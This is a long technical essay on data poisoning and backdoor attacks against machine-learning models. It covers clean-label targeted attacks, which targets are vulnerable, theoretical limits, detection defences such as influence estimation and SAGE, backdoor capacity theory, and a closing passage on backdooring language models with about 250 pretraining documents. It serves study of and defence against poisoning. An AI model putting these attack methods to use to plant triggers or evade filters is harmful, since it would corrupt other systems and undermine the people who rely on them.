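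The stricter benchmark allows only half as large a change to each pixel as the other CIFAR-10 test, and it fixes 100 scenarios in advance. Earlier attacks scored between 0% and 4% on it. In the benchmark's three rows, the attacker designed the poison on a ResNet-18, so the last two show the results when the victim used a different architecture. The first two rows of the table use only ten targets each, with eight newly trained networks per target, so the averages could shift noticeably with a different ten. Those two rows have similar poison counts although the fractions differ twentyfold, but the datasets and the size of the changes differ too.

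### Why there is so little to see

The poisoned images have correct labels, and in the ImageNet attack no pixel changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels. Zhu (2019) points out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that overall accuracy doesn't reveal the attack either, because only one prediction changes.

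A single poisoned dog among the fish is odd in feature space, so a search for odd training examples might find it. But in networks trained from scratch on Geiping and colleagues' poison, the poisoned images had much the same features as clean ones, and outlier filters did little better than guessing. Leave-one-out scores would probably miss these images too, because hundreds of them have the same effect.

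### Some targets are much easier than others

Studies of these attacks usually choose targets at random and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that few targets have a success rate near this average. They repeated Geiping and colleagues' attack on 100 aeroplane photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels in turn and training eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks worked on all eight networks and 17.44% worked on three or fewer.

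Xu and colleagues wanted to predict the difference from clean models alone, without running an attack. Their main measure, *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA), is the share of correct answers that networks give for an image over the whole course of training:

$$\text{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MT} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{m,t}(x) = y\right]$$

Here $f_{m,t}$ is the $m$-th network after $t$ passes through the data, $y$ is the correct label, and the bracketed term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks, each trained for 40 passes, so every image gets 4,000 checks. An image whose predicted label keeps changing during training lies close to a decision boundary, so a small push should move it across.

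For the 50 aeroplanes with the highest EPA, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time, against 93.83% for the 50 with the lowest. Part of this gap may be spurious, because clean networks get some low-EPA images wrong anyway and may already give them the attacker's label. Another of their comparisons avoids the problem. It uses only aeroplanes that clean networks end up classifying correctly with near certainty:

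| Aeroplanes, with "bird" as the attacker's label | Average EPA | Final confidence in the correct label | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher EPA | 0.996 | 99.85% | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.925 | 99.99% | 90.5% |

The finished networks were slightly more confident about the more vulnerable group. A developer therefore cannot judge from the final confidence alone how easily somebody could poison an image, and has to look at how the networks reached that confidence.

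EPA matters more when the attacker has fewer examples. With 500 poisoned images aimed at dogs, the attack's success rate was above 96% for both high and low EPA. With 50, it was 26.3% for high EPA and 66.2% for low EPA.

The measure works much less well away from the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success rate was only −0.144 for Geiping and colleagues' attack, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation. For another attack the correlation was −0.511. The prediction failed altogether on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where in one test the attack succeeded in 65.6% of attempts on high-EPA images and 25.0% on low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and the networks' outputs during training are noisy.

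EPA also ignores which wrong label the attacker wants, which can greatly affect the success rate. For photographs of ships, attacks succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest wrong label and 93% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a *poisoning distance*, which is how far the weights must move, in a single step in the direction that favours the wrong label, before the model predicts that label. Computing it requires only the weights of a clean model. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average distance was larger for the hardest wrong label than for the easiest, so the measure is better than chance but not reliable.

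Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets, which seems right for judging the threat to one particular image. But an attacker who doesn't mind which image the network gets wrong can pick an easy one, so the average understates the danger in that case. They also advise defenders to give low-EPA images extra protection, which addresses this threat.

### How many poisoned examples defeat any defence

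The experiments show how many examples particular attacks needed against ordinary training. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) ask how many would defeat every possible defence. Let $n$ be the number of clean examples the best available learner needs to classify an input $x_0$ correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that an adversary who changes on the order of $N/n$ examples in a training set of $N$ can reduce any learner to guessing on $x_0$.

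If an input needs about 10,000 clean examples and the training set holds a million, the lethal dose is of the order of

$$\frac{N}{n} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = 100$$

examples, or one in 10,000, ignoring constants. The intuition is that a random sample of 10,000 from this training set would contain about one poisoned example, so the learner can no longer count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

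Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple tasks, of which *instance memorisation* is the most relevant here. There are $m$ equally common inputs, and the label of one gives no information about the label of any other, so a learner can get $x_0$ right only by having seen it or by luck. After $m$ random examples, the chance of having seen it at least once is about 63%, so $n$ is of order $m$. In a training set of $N$ examples, $x_0$ appears about $N/m$ times. An adversary who finds and changes these examples removes everything the data contained about $x_0$, so no training method can help. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, he has to find and change about 100 examples.

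They also give a more general argument. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions that call for different labels on $x_0$, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples, and an adversary can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing a fraction $\delta$ of it. If $1/\delta$ examples are also enough, the two results together imply the conjecture.

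Changing $N/n$ examples is sometimes not enough. It takes several thousand tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time. But $\delta$ is 0.02, so the adversary has to change one toss in fifty to make the coins look alike, which is far more than one in several thousand. The figure of $N/n$ is therefore easier to trust when correct labels contain little randomness.

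The conjecture applies to single inputs, so it suggests why some targets are harder to poison than others. The prediction for an ordinary aeroplane that a network learns from 100 examples could withstand on the order of 10,000 poisons in the same million training examples, while the prediction for an atypical one that needs 10,000 examples could withstand only about 100. These numbers assume the best possible defence against an adversary who knows the distribution of clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. An outsider who posts photographs online may need more poisons because he can't delete anything, or fewer because ordinary training is far from the best defence, as the single poisoned dog shows. If the conjecture is true, defences that take a vote among many separately trained models are within a constant factor of the best possible, given a good enough learner.

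### The best achievable error

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) calculates how low the error can be when an adversary sees the training set and the target, then changes a share $\eta$ of the training examples. This minimum error depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way using two labels.

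| Setting | Best achievable result |
|---|---|
| Some classifier in the class makes no errors | error of order $d\eta$ |
| No such classifier need exist | error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ above that of the best classifier |

Hanneke and colleagues proved the $d\eta$ result in 2022. Chornomaz and colleagues added the $\sqrt{d\eta}$ result, which holds up to logarithmic factors. For $d = 100$ and 100 poisoned examples in a million, $d\eta$ is 1% and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 10%. Noise in the data therefore makes targeted poisoning much more damaging in the worst case. If $d$ is 10,000 instead, both expressions reach 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the 100 examples in the instance-memorisation case.

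The factor $d$ arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes on the data relevant to one prediction. Suppose the training data consists of tosses of $d$ different coins, each tossed equally often, and the learner has to predict one more toss of a single coin. The adversary knows which coin it will be and changes only that coin's tosses. Since these make up $1/d$ of the data, changing a share $\eta$ of all the data changes a share $d\eta$ of that coin's tosses.

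The square root comes from nearly fair coins. With one coin, a good learner must predict tails when the chance of heads is somewhat below one half and heads when it is somewhat above, so its prediction has to change from almost always tails to almost always heads as the chance of heads increases by about $2\sqrt{\eta}$. Somewhere in that range, altering a share $\eta$ of the tosses shifts the probability of predicting heads by at least the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. The adversary chooses a coin with that bias, looks at the outcome the learner has to predict, and alters the tosses to make the learner less likely to predict it.

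A learner without randomness does much worse, because its prediction must switch from tails to heads at some point as the number of heads in the data increases. Hanneke and colleagues showed that the adversary can drive this learner's error close to 1, since a fair coin usually gives a number of heads close enough to that point for the adversary to force the wrong answer. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this with a learner that picks its classifier at random, favouring those that fit the data well. They also show that a learner can achieve the same guarantee when the adversary sees the random choices in advance.

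None of this gives a useful guarantee for large networks. The small Inception network that fitted 50,000 random labels presumably has an equivalent $d$ of at least 50,000, so one poisoned example in 50,000 makes the bound trivial. A defence for such networks therefore has to rely on some regularity in the data or in the attack. A single poisoned image may still fail, because real images are far more predictable than the worst case.

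### Finding the target by its influences

One such regularity arises because the attacker can poison only a small part of the training set. If a few hundred examples out of a million change a prediction, each must have an unusually large influence on it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, therefore search for inputs whose predictions depend on an unusually large number of highly influential training examples. Ordinary predictions mostly have many weak influences and very few strong ones.

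To avoid retraining, they start from an existing estimate that uses copies of the network saved during training:

$$\text{influence of } i \text{ on } j \;\approx\; \sum_t a_t \, \langle g_i^{(t)}, g_j^{(t)} \rangle$$

The gradient $g_i^{(t)}$ gives the direction and strength of example $i$'s push on the weights at saved copy $t$. The gradient $g_j^{(t)}$ gives the same for the input under examination, using its predicted label, and $a_t$ is the training step size. The product is large when both pushes are strong and point the same way.

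This estimate tends to miss poison, because examples that the network labels confidently push only weakly. Clean-label poison often has a low loss, since its labels are correct. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length, which leaves only the directions to compare:

$$\sum_t a_t \, \frac{\langle g_i^{(t)}, g_j^{(t)} \rangle}{\|g_i^{(t)}\| \, \|g_j^{(t)}\|}$$

In a simple demonstration, 150 handwritten zeros were added to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes and labelled as aeroplanes. These training zeros should have been the main influence on how the network classified a new zero, but the old estimates consistently failed to rank them highly. The correction improved a standard measure of ranking quality by a factor of up to 25.

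The corrected method often found all the poisoned examples in attacks on image, text and speech models without flagging a clean one, though its average result was worse. It should suit Geiping and colleagues' attack particularly well, because that attack makes the poisoned images push the model in the same direction as a mislabelled target, and the method measures this agreement. Unlike a leave-one-out score, the method also works on groups of similar poisoned images.

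A defender needs the training set, the saved copies of the network and a list of inputs to examine, but no clean reference set. The list is hard to choose, because the method cannot find the attack unless the attacker's photograph is on it. Xu and colleagues' measures could help to choose the inputs. However, images that are easy to attack are often atypical, and an atypical image may legitimately depend on one or two training photographs that resemble it. An attack with hundreds of poisoned images should stand out from these legitimate cases, but an attack with only one might not.

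### Cleaning the data from a few known examples

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a small set of training examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, and it needs no list of possible targets. For CIFAR-10 the set had 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Other defences that rely on a clean reference set commonly assume between 100 and 10,000 verified images, and a single undetected poisoned image among 100 was enough to make one of these defences perform worse than guessing.

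Twenty-two images are far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares features instead. A separate network, which Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, computes the features of every image. Each unverified image $i$ then gets a poison score, an average over the verified set $G$ in which similar images count for more:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{s \cdot \text{sim}(i,j)} \, v_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{s \cdot \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

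Here $v_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the features, and $s$ sets how strongly the nearest images dominate. SAGE removes every image with a score of at least 0.5. The network that computes the features never trains on the poisoned data, so the poison cannot affect the features.

Han and colleagues tested three targeted clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisoned images and pixel changes of up to 16 steps. The attacks were feature collision, from Shafahi and colleagues; Bullseye Polytope, a later attack that places the poison around the target in feature space; and gradient matching, from Geiping and colleagues. The table shows averages over 20 poisoned datasets.

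| Attack | Success rate without defence | Success rate with SAGE | Poisoned images found, of 500 | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 497 | 272 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 496 | 336 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 480 | 417 |

Results were similar for pixel changes of 8 and 22 steps. SAGE found at least 480 poisoned images on average in every setting, and 35–51% of the images it removed were clean. That is a false positive rate of about 0.6–1%, which does little harm when 500 images are poisoned. With 50 poisoned images and the same rates as for gradient matching, about nine in ten removed images would be clean.

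Something other than the cleaning may have contributed to the drop in success rate. In the gradient-matching test, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.9% under SAGE, which is surprising because SAGE discarded less than 2% of the data. A rival method that removed only 39 of the 500 poisoned images also cut the success rate from 95% to 10%. Perhaps the retraining itself weakened the attack. The number of poisoned images found doesn't depend on retraining, so it is better evidence for SAGE than the drop in success rate.

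On Tiny ImageNet, the method found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. The attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, but with 20 trials that means a drop from six successes to two. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of mistakes in the verified set, or attackers who design their poison to evade SAGE. They acknowledge that the method relies on the poisoned images resembling one another, which an attacker might be able to avoid by accepting a less effective attack.

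Of SAGE's requirements, the two confirmed poisoned images may take the most work to obtain. At a poison fraction of 1%, an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would have to examine about 200 random images to find two, and an inspector who missed 86% would need about 1,400. At the 0.05% used in the ImageNet attack, the numbers are about 4,000 and 29,000. SAGE is therefore most practical for a developer who already has evidence of an attack, such as a suspicious prediction whose most influential training examples an expert can examine.

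## Proving when spare capacity permits a backdoor

A targeted attack has to change only one prediction, whereas a backdoor has to change the prediction for almost any input that contains the trigger and leave predictions on ordinary inputs alone. The model therefore needs enough capacity to learn a second rule besides the one the developer wants. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a class of models has this spare capacity.

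### The attacker's task

Manoj and Blum consider classification with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. A *true labeller* $h^*$ gives every possible input its correct label and belongs to the class of models $\mathcal{H}$ that the developer trains. The training algorithm picks a model from $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the fewest errors on the training set.

A *patch* is a function that adds a trigger to an input, for example by inserting an odd phrase into an email. The trigger may be conspicuous, but adding it must not change the input's true label. Spam with an odd phrase in it is still spam. The attacker chooses a patch from a fixed set of allowed patches.

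He also chooses a target label $t$ and a poison count $m$. He then draws $m$ ordinary examples whose true label is the opposite of $t$, patches them and labels them $t$. Every poisoned example therefore has a wrong label, so the theory does not cover clean-label poison. The attack succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- Some model in $\mathcal{H}$ fits the whole training set, clean and poisoned, without a single error.
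- However many clean examples the developer collects, the trained model gives the label $t$ to at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new patched inputs from the opposite class, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Clean accuracy requires no separate condition, because in this setting a model that fits a large enough clean training set without error will very probably be accurate on new clean data too.

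### Memorisation capacity

The memorisation capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that a class of models can label at will while staying correct on clean data. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, there must be a model $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ such that

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

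Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. The sets must be irrelevant to the task, meaning that clean data fall into them with probability zero. Otherwise a model that mislabelled one of them would sometimes be wrong on clean data. For backdoors, each set must also consist of everything that one allowed patch produces from the class opposite to the target label.

Memorisation capacity is never larger than the VC dimension, but it can be much smaller, because it counts only the freedom left over once the model has learned the task. It differs from memorisation in Feldman's sense, which concerns rare examples that a model must memorise to do the task well. A class of models could have to memorise many rare examples, such as hairless cats, and still have no capacity left for a trigger.

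Spare capacity can exist even where clean data cover the whole space. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes twice over that range, and a model's predicted label may change up to ten times. Giving a single point the wrong label uses up two changes, one on each side of it. The models can therefore fit at least $(10-2)/2 = 4$ such exceptions, which don't affect clean accuracy because a single point has probability zero.

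### Capacity of one and capacity of zero

Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the memorisation capacity for the allowed patches is at least 1. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

The proof that the attack works starts from the definition. With a capacity of at least 1, some model is right on all clean data and also gives every patched input the label $t$. The training algorithm may not find that particular model, but it will find one that makes no errors on the training set. The poisoned examples can then count as a small training set of their own, for the task of labelling patched inputs $t$. By a standard result of learning theory, a model that fits enough random examples of a task without error is right on nearly all new ones. The number of poisoned examples that suffices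 is of the order of

$$m \approx \frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of clean examples does not appear in this formula. If 60 poisoned examples are enough when the developer has a thousand clean ones, they are also enough when the developer has a billion, so the poisoned fraction can be arbitrarily small. More clean data would help if no model could fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, but here one model fits them all.

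The attack fails without spare capacity. Suppose it succeeded against a class with capacity zero. If patched inputs sometimes occurred among clean data, the backdoored model would get them wrong, and with enough clean data the training algorithm would not choose that model. So patched inputs must have probability zero in the clean data. The true labeller and the backdoored model are both right on clean data but give patched inputs opposite labels. The class can therefore label patched inputs either way and still be right on clean data, so its capacity is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption.

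For flat boundaries through the origin in three dimensions, the VC dimension is 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 60 poisoned examples, ignoring constants. For the small Inception network that fitted 50,000 random labels, it would give at least 500,000, ten times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Real attacks on such networks need far fewer examples, since the formula gives a sufficient number, which may be much larger than the minimum. Manoj and Blum caution that their results do not automatically apply to deep networks, because VC-dimension arguments do not explain why those networks generalise.

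Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, point out that Manoj and Blum's count can be very large, and prove that a single poisoned example can be enough for linear models and a common type of neural network. Their attacker does not know the training data but knows the training method, the number of clean examples and some bounds, such as the largest size a clean input can have. The poisoned example may have to be enormous. In their bound for linear classifiers, its size grows with the number of clean examples unless the clean data have no component in its direction. In tests on real datasets, examples much smaller than the bound requires were enough. They did not study whether a defender would notice the poison, but a developer who checks input sizes would presumably catch an example far larger than the rest.

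### An unused dimension

A linear example shows where the room for a backdoor comes from. Each input has three coordinates, but all clean data lie in the plane $x_3 = 0$, and the correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The patch adds 5 to $x_3$. It leaves $x_1$ alone, so the true label stays the same. Now compare the correct rule, $\text{sign}(x_1)$, with the rule $\text{sign}(x_1 - x_3)$:

| Input | True label | $\text{sign}(x_1)$ | $\text{sign}(x_1 - x_3)$ |
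|---|---|---|---|
| Clean $(2, 1, 0)$ | + | + | + |
| Clean $(-3, 4, 0)$ | − | − | − |
| Patched $(2, 1, 5)$ | + | + | − |
| Patched $(-3, 4, 5)$ | − | − | − |
| Patched $(7, 1, 5)$ | + | + | + |

Both rules classify every clean point correctly, because $x_3$ is always zero on clean data. But the second rule flips every patched point with $x_1$ between 0 and 5. It does not flip the patched point at $x_1 = 7$, but the rule $\text{sign}(x_1 - 2x_3)$ does. As long as the clean data are bounded, a large enough weight on $x_3$ flips every patched point with positive $x_1$.

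Any value of this weight fits the clean data equally well, so the attacker's examples determine it. If clean data lie in an $s$-dimensional part of a $d$-dimensional space, linear classifiers have a memorisation capacity of at least $d - s$, which is 1 here. A dataset of images in which ten corner pixels are always black has at least ten unused dimensions. The attacker does not need to know which dimensions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction is very likely to work if there are enough unused dimensions and the clean points lie some distance from the true boundary.

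In the example with zero capacity, the clean data fill a solid convex region, such as a ball around the origin, and every small part of that region has a nonzero probability of containing a clean point. Patched inputs must also stay in this region. The models are again flat boundaries through the origin. If a model's boundary tilts even slightly away from the true one, the model is wrong in the wedge between them. Some clean data fall in that wedge, so the attacker cannot plant a backdoor without causing errors on clean data.

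Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that leave the model right on clean data with probability exactly 1. Suppose that in the first example $x_3$ is spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 among clean points, and $x_1$ is spread evenly between −5 and 5. The capacity is now zero, so no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's definition. Yet the rule $\text{sign}(x_1 - x_3)$ gets only about one clean point in 2,000 wrong and still flips nearly every patched positive point. If an attacker supplies more than about one poisoned example for every 2,000 clean ones, this backdoored rule makes fewer training errors than the correct rule.

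In this variant, the attack depends on the poison fraction, so adding clean data protects the developer. A fixed number of poisoned examples is guaranteed to be enough only if the model can learn the trigger without performing any worse on clean data. Real data rarely leave a dimension completely unused, though a trigger invented for the attack may use one that is nearly unused.

A developer can also reduce the spare capacity by restricting the model. Suppose every clean point is at least 10 units from the true boundary. The developer requires each training example to score at least 1 on the correct side, and limits the weights so that the score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. The true rule still fits the clean data, but a patch of length 5 can change a score by at most 0.5, and flipping a label takes a change of at least 2. Manoj and Blum prove that with enough poison no permitted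 rule fits the whole training set, so the developer can tell that something is wrong. The method requires patches no longer than the distance between the clean data and the boundary.

### Filtering poison and ignoring triggers

A developer who suspects a backdoor could try to remove the poisoned examples, or could leave them in and try to train a model that ignores triggers. Manoj and Blum prove that these two problems are nearly equivalent under certain assumptions.

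They measure resistance to triggers with a *robust loss*, which is the share of examples that the model gets wrong after the worst allowed patch:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x, y) \in S} \; \max_{\text{allowed patches } p} \mathbb{1}\left[h(p(x)) \neq y\right]$$

Training a model to minimise this loss is a form of *adversarial training*. A filter solves the problem if adversarial training on the examples it keeps produces a model that resists every allowed patch. One direction of the equivalence follows almost immediately, because a developer with a good filter can filter the data and then train on what remains.

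The other direction turns a method of robust training into a filter:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust model on each half.
3. Let each model label the half it was not trained on.
4. Delete every example whose given label differs from the model's.

A robust model labels a patched spam email "spam" despite its odd phrase. The attacker labelled it "legitimate", so the filter deletes it because the two labels disagree. The filter also deletes every clean example that the robust model gets wrong, probably including many that are rare but correctly labelled. Manoj and Blum write that, before this result, it was unclear whether every robust method had to filter the data. Under their assumptions, any method that works in effect solves the filtering problem too.

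The most important assumption is that the developer knows the set of allowed patches. This is reasonable if the set consists of all small changes to an image. It is much less reasonable for text, where a trigger could be any phrase and the developer would need to describe every change that preserves the meaning. The equivalence also requires wrong labels on the poisoned examples, plenty of clean data and a limit on the complexity of the robust loss. Poison may make up at most a third of the training set in one direction of the equivalence and a sixth in the other. To obtain a filter for a given poison fraction, the developer needs a robust method that tolerates twice that fraction, which is why the two problems are only nearly equivalent. The proofs concern how much data the developer needs, but they give a practical algorithm only if there is an efficient way to minimise the robust loss.

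Manoj and Blum tested a related theorem about detection on MNIST. Clean examples require the model to label a 7 as a 7, whatever allowed patch it carries, while poisoned examples require it to label a 7 with the trigger as a 0. If there are many poisoned examples, no model can do both, and the robust loss stays high. The developer can therefore minimise the robust loss and conclude that the model resists the trigger if the loss is low, or that the data are suspect if it is high.

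In the trial, the trigger was a faint X in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted every digit with the X classified as a 0. The adversarial training covered any change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trigger was within that limit.

| Poison fraction | Ordinary training: test error | Ordinary training: attack success rate | Adversarial training: robust loss on training data | Adversarial training: test error | Adversarial training: attack success rate |
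|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| 15% | 1% | 100% | 24% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 2% | 100% | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% | 1% | 100% | 41% | 6% | 5% |

Results were similar when the attacker targeted each of the other nine digits. Ordinary training produced a perfect backdoor that did not show up in the test error. Adversarial training removed nearly all of the backdoor, and the robust loss rose with the amount of poison.

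The rise is a poor way to detect small attacks, though. The smallest attack in the trial used about 3,000 poisoned images, and the rise was roughly as large as the poison fraction. Manoj and Blum estimated the robust loss from 5,000 training images, which makes it accurate only to about 2 percentage points, so a few dozen poisoned images among 60,000 would not show up. To notice any rise, the developer would also have to know that 9% is normal. Against small attacks, a developer would have to rely on the trained model's resistance to triggers, which probably extends only to triggers within the 0.3 limit.

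### How strong a trigger has to be

Memorisation capacity determines whether a backdoor can exist, but it does not quantify how effective a given attack is, as *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) points out. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, September 2026) quantifies effectiveness for a model small enough to solve exactly.

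Their clean data form two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds, one for each class, which vary at least a little in every direction. There is no exactly unused dimension, so the attacker has to overcome some resistance from the clean data. He takes a share $\pi$ of one class, shifts each of these examples by a distance $\alpha$ in a trigger direction $v$, and gives them the other label. (The two classes are equally large, so the poison fraction in the whole training set is $\pi/2$.) The model is a single neuron:

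$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

The predicted label is the sign of $f(x)$, and training minimises the squared error. The direction $u$ is the neuron's only feature. Seddik and Seddik compare two neurons, one with a fixed feature unrelated to the trigger and one whose feature has aligned with the trigger during training.

With a fixed feature, training sets $\beta$ to zero and leaves a linear classifier. The poisoned examples tilt the weights $w$ against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger moves an input a distance $\alpha$ along that direction, so it changes the input's score in proportion to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$.

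With a learned feature, the squared term acts as a trigger detector. Training gives it a weight $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. For an input with the trigger, the square $(u \cdot x)^2$ is itself proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the score changes in proportion to $\pi\alpha^4$. An attacker who wants the same success rate with less poison has to keep this quantity constant by making the trigger stronger:

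| | Fixed feature | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity that determines success | $\pi\alpha^2$ | $\pi\alpha^4$ |
| Required trigger strength | proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ | proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$ |
| With 100 times less poison | 10 times as strong | about 3.2 times as strong |
| With 10,000 times less poison | 100 times as strong | 10 times as strong |

These laws hold when $\pi$ is small and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. If clean accuracy is 93% and an attacker who poisons one in 10,000 examples of a class wants a 90% success rate, the formulas give a trigger size of about 250 standard deviations of the clean data with a fixed feature, and about 19 with a learned one. Feature learning allows a much smaller trigger, but 19 standard deviations is still far outside the clean data for anyone who knows which direction to check.

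In either case, clean accuracy changes only at order $\pi^2$, because the poison makes the model slightly worse on the class the attacker took examples from and, to first order, better on the other class by the same amount. A developer who measured accuracy separately for each class could in principle see the shift. But in the same case with $\pi = 1\%$, the formulas imply that accuracy on each class changes by only about 0.3 percentage points.

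In this case, the success rate also cannot exceed about 98.5%, however strong the trigger is. Feature learning doesn't raise this limit, but it lets the attacker get near it with a weaker trigger.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, but the result matches those experiments only partly. If the poison count stays fixed while the clean data grow a hundredfold, $\pi$ falls a hundredfold, and the trigger still has to become 3.2 times as strong. The model therefore explains why extra clean data protect less than linear theory predicts, but not why they might give no protection at all. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a phrase in a document.

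The formulas fit well with Manoj and Blum's result. For a trigger along one of the data's main axes, the required strength is proportional to the spread of the clean data along that axis. It falls to zero as the spread does, and in that limit the clean data doesn't use the dimension. (Seddik and Seddik at one point claim that directions with a large spread need weaker triggers, which contradicts their own formula.) Peinemann and colleagues cite an earlier result for normally distributed data that agrees with the formula, in which the direction with the smallest variance makes the best trigger.

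### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the two laws on pairs of classes from three image collections: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and spread of each pair, drew 10,000 artificial points from Gaussian distributions with these properties, and trained the neuron on them. The fitted exponents were about −1/4 and −1/2. This confirms the mathematics for realistic averages and spreads, but it does not test the assumption that the data are Gaussian, because the artificial points all were.

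The attack succeeded far more often with the learned feature than with the linear model. With $\pi = 1\%$ and a trigger strength of 1 on MNIST, the success rates were 97% and 15%. For ships and birds at a strength of 3, they were 97% and 28%. Poison left clean accuracy almost unchanged throughout. The theory predicts the same clean accuracy for both models, but on MNIST it was 97% with the learned feature and 85% with the linear model. Part of the gap in success rates may therefore have some other cause.

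A separate test compared a neural network trained with its features effectively frozen to the same network trained with features free to change. The network with learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction tested, on artificial data and on all three image collections. This is better evidence that the effect extends beyond a single neuron, though it supports the direction of the effect more than the exact exponents.

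The calculation also assumes that the feature aligns with the trigger as closely as possible. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature direction together with everything else, at $\pi = 10\%$, it reached 95% of the greatest possible overlap with a weak trigger and 64% with a strong one. The attack's success rate was still within 3 percentage points of the best any direction could achieve.

The less demanding law applies even with much less overlap. The threshold is roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, or 10% when the attacker poisons one in 10,000 examples of a class. A random, frozen direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically has an overlap of about 2%, which is too low. A network that learns its features at all could plausibly exceed 10%. But the fitted exponents come from values of $\pi$ between 1% and 36%, so applying them to the tiny poison fractions in very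 large training sets is an extrapolation.

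## Poisoning language models with 250 documents

In theory, if a model can learn the trigger without getting worse at anything else, an attacker doesn't need more poisoned examples as the clean data grows. Language models are an obvious place to test this, because developers train them on billions of tokens of web text and anyone can publish a web page. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that share is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, so the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

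### The pretraining experiment

The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of general text. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and trained each combination with three random seeds.

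The planted behaviour was harmless. A poisoned model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests cannot be measured at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will comply with or without the trigger.

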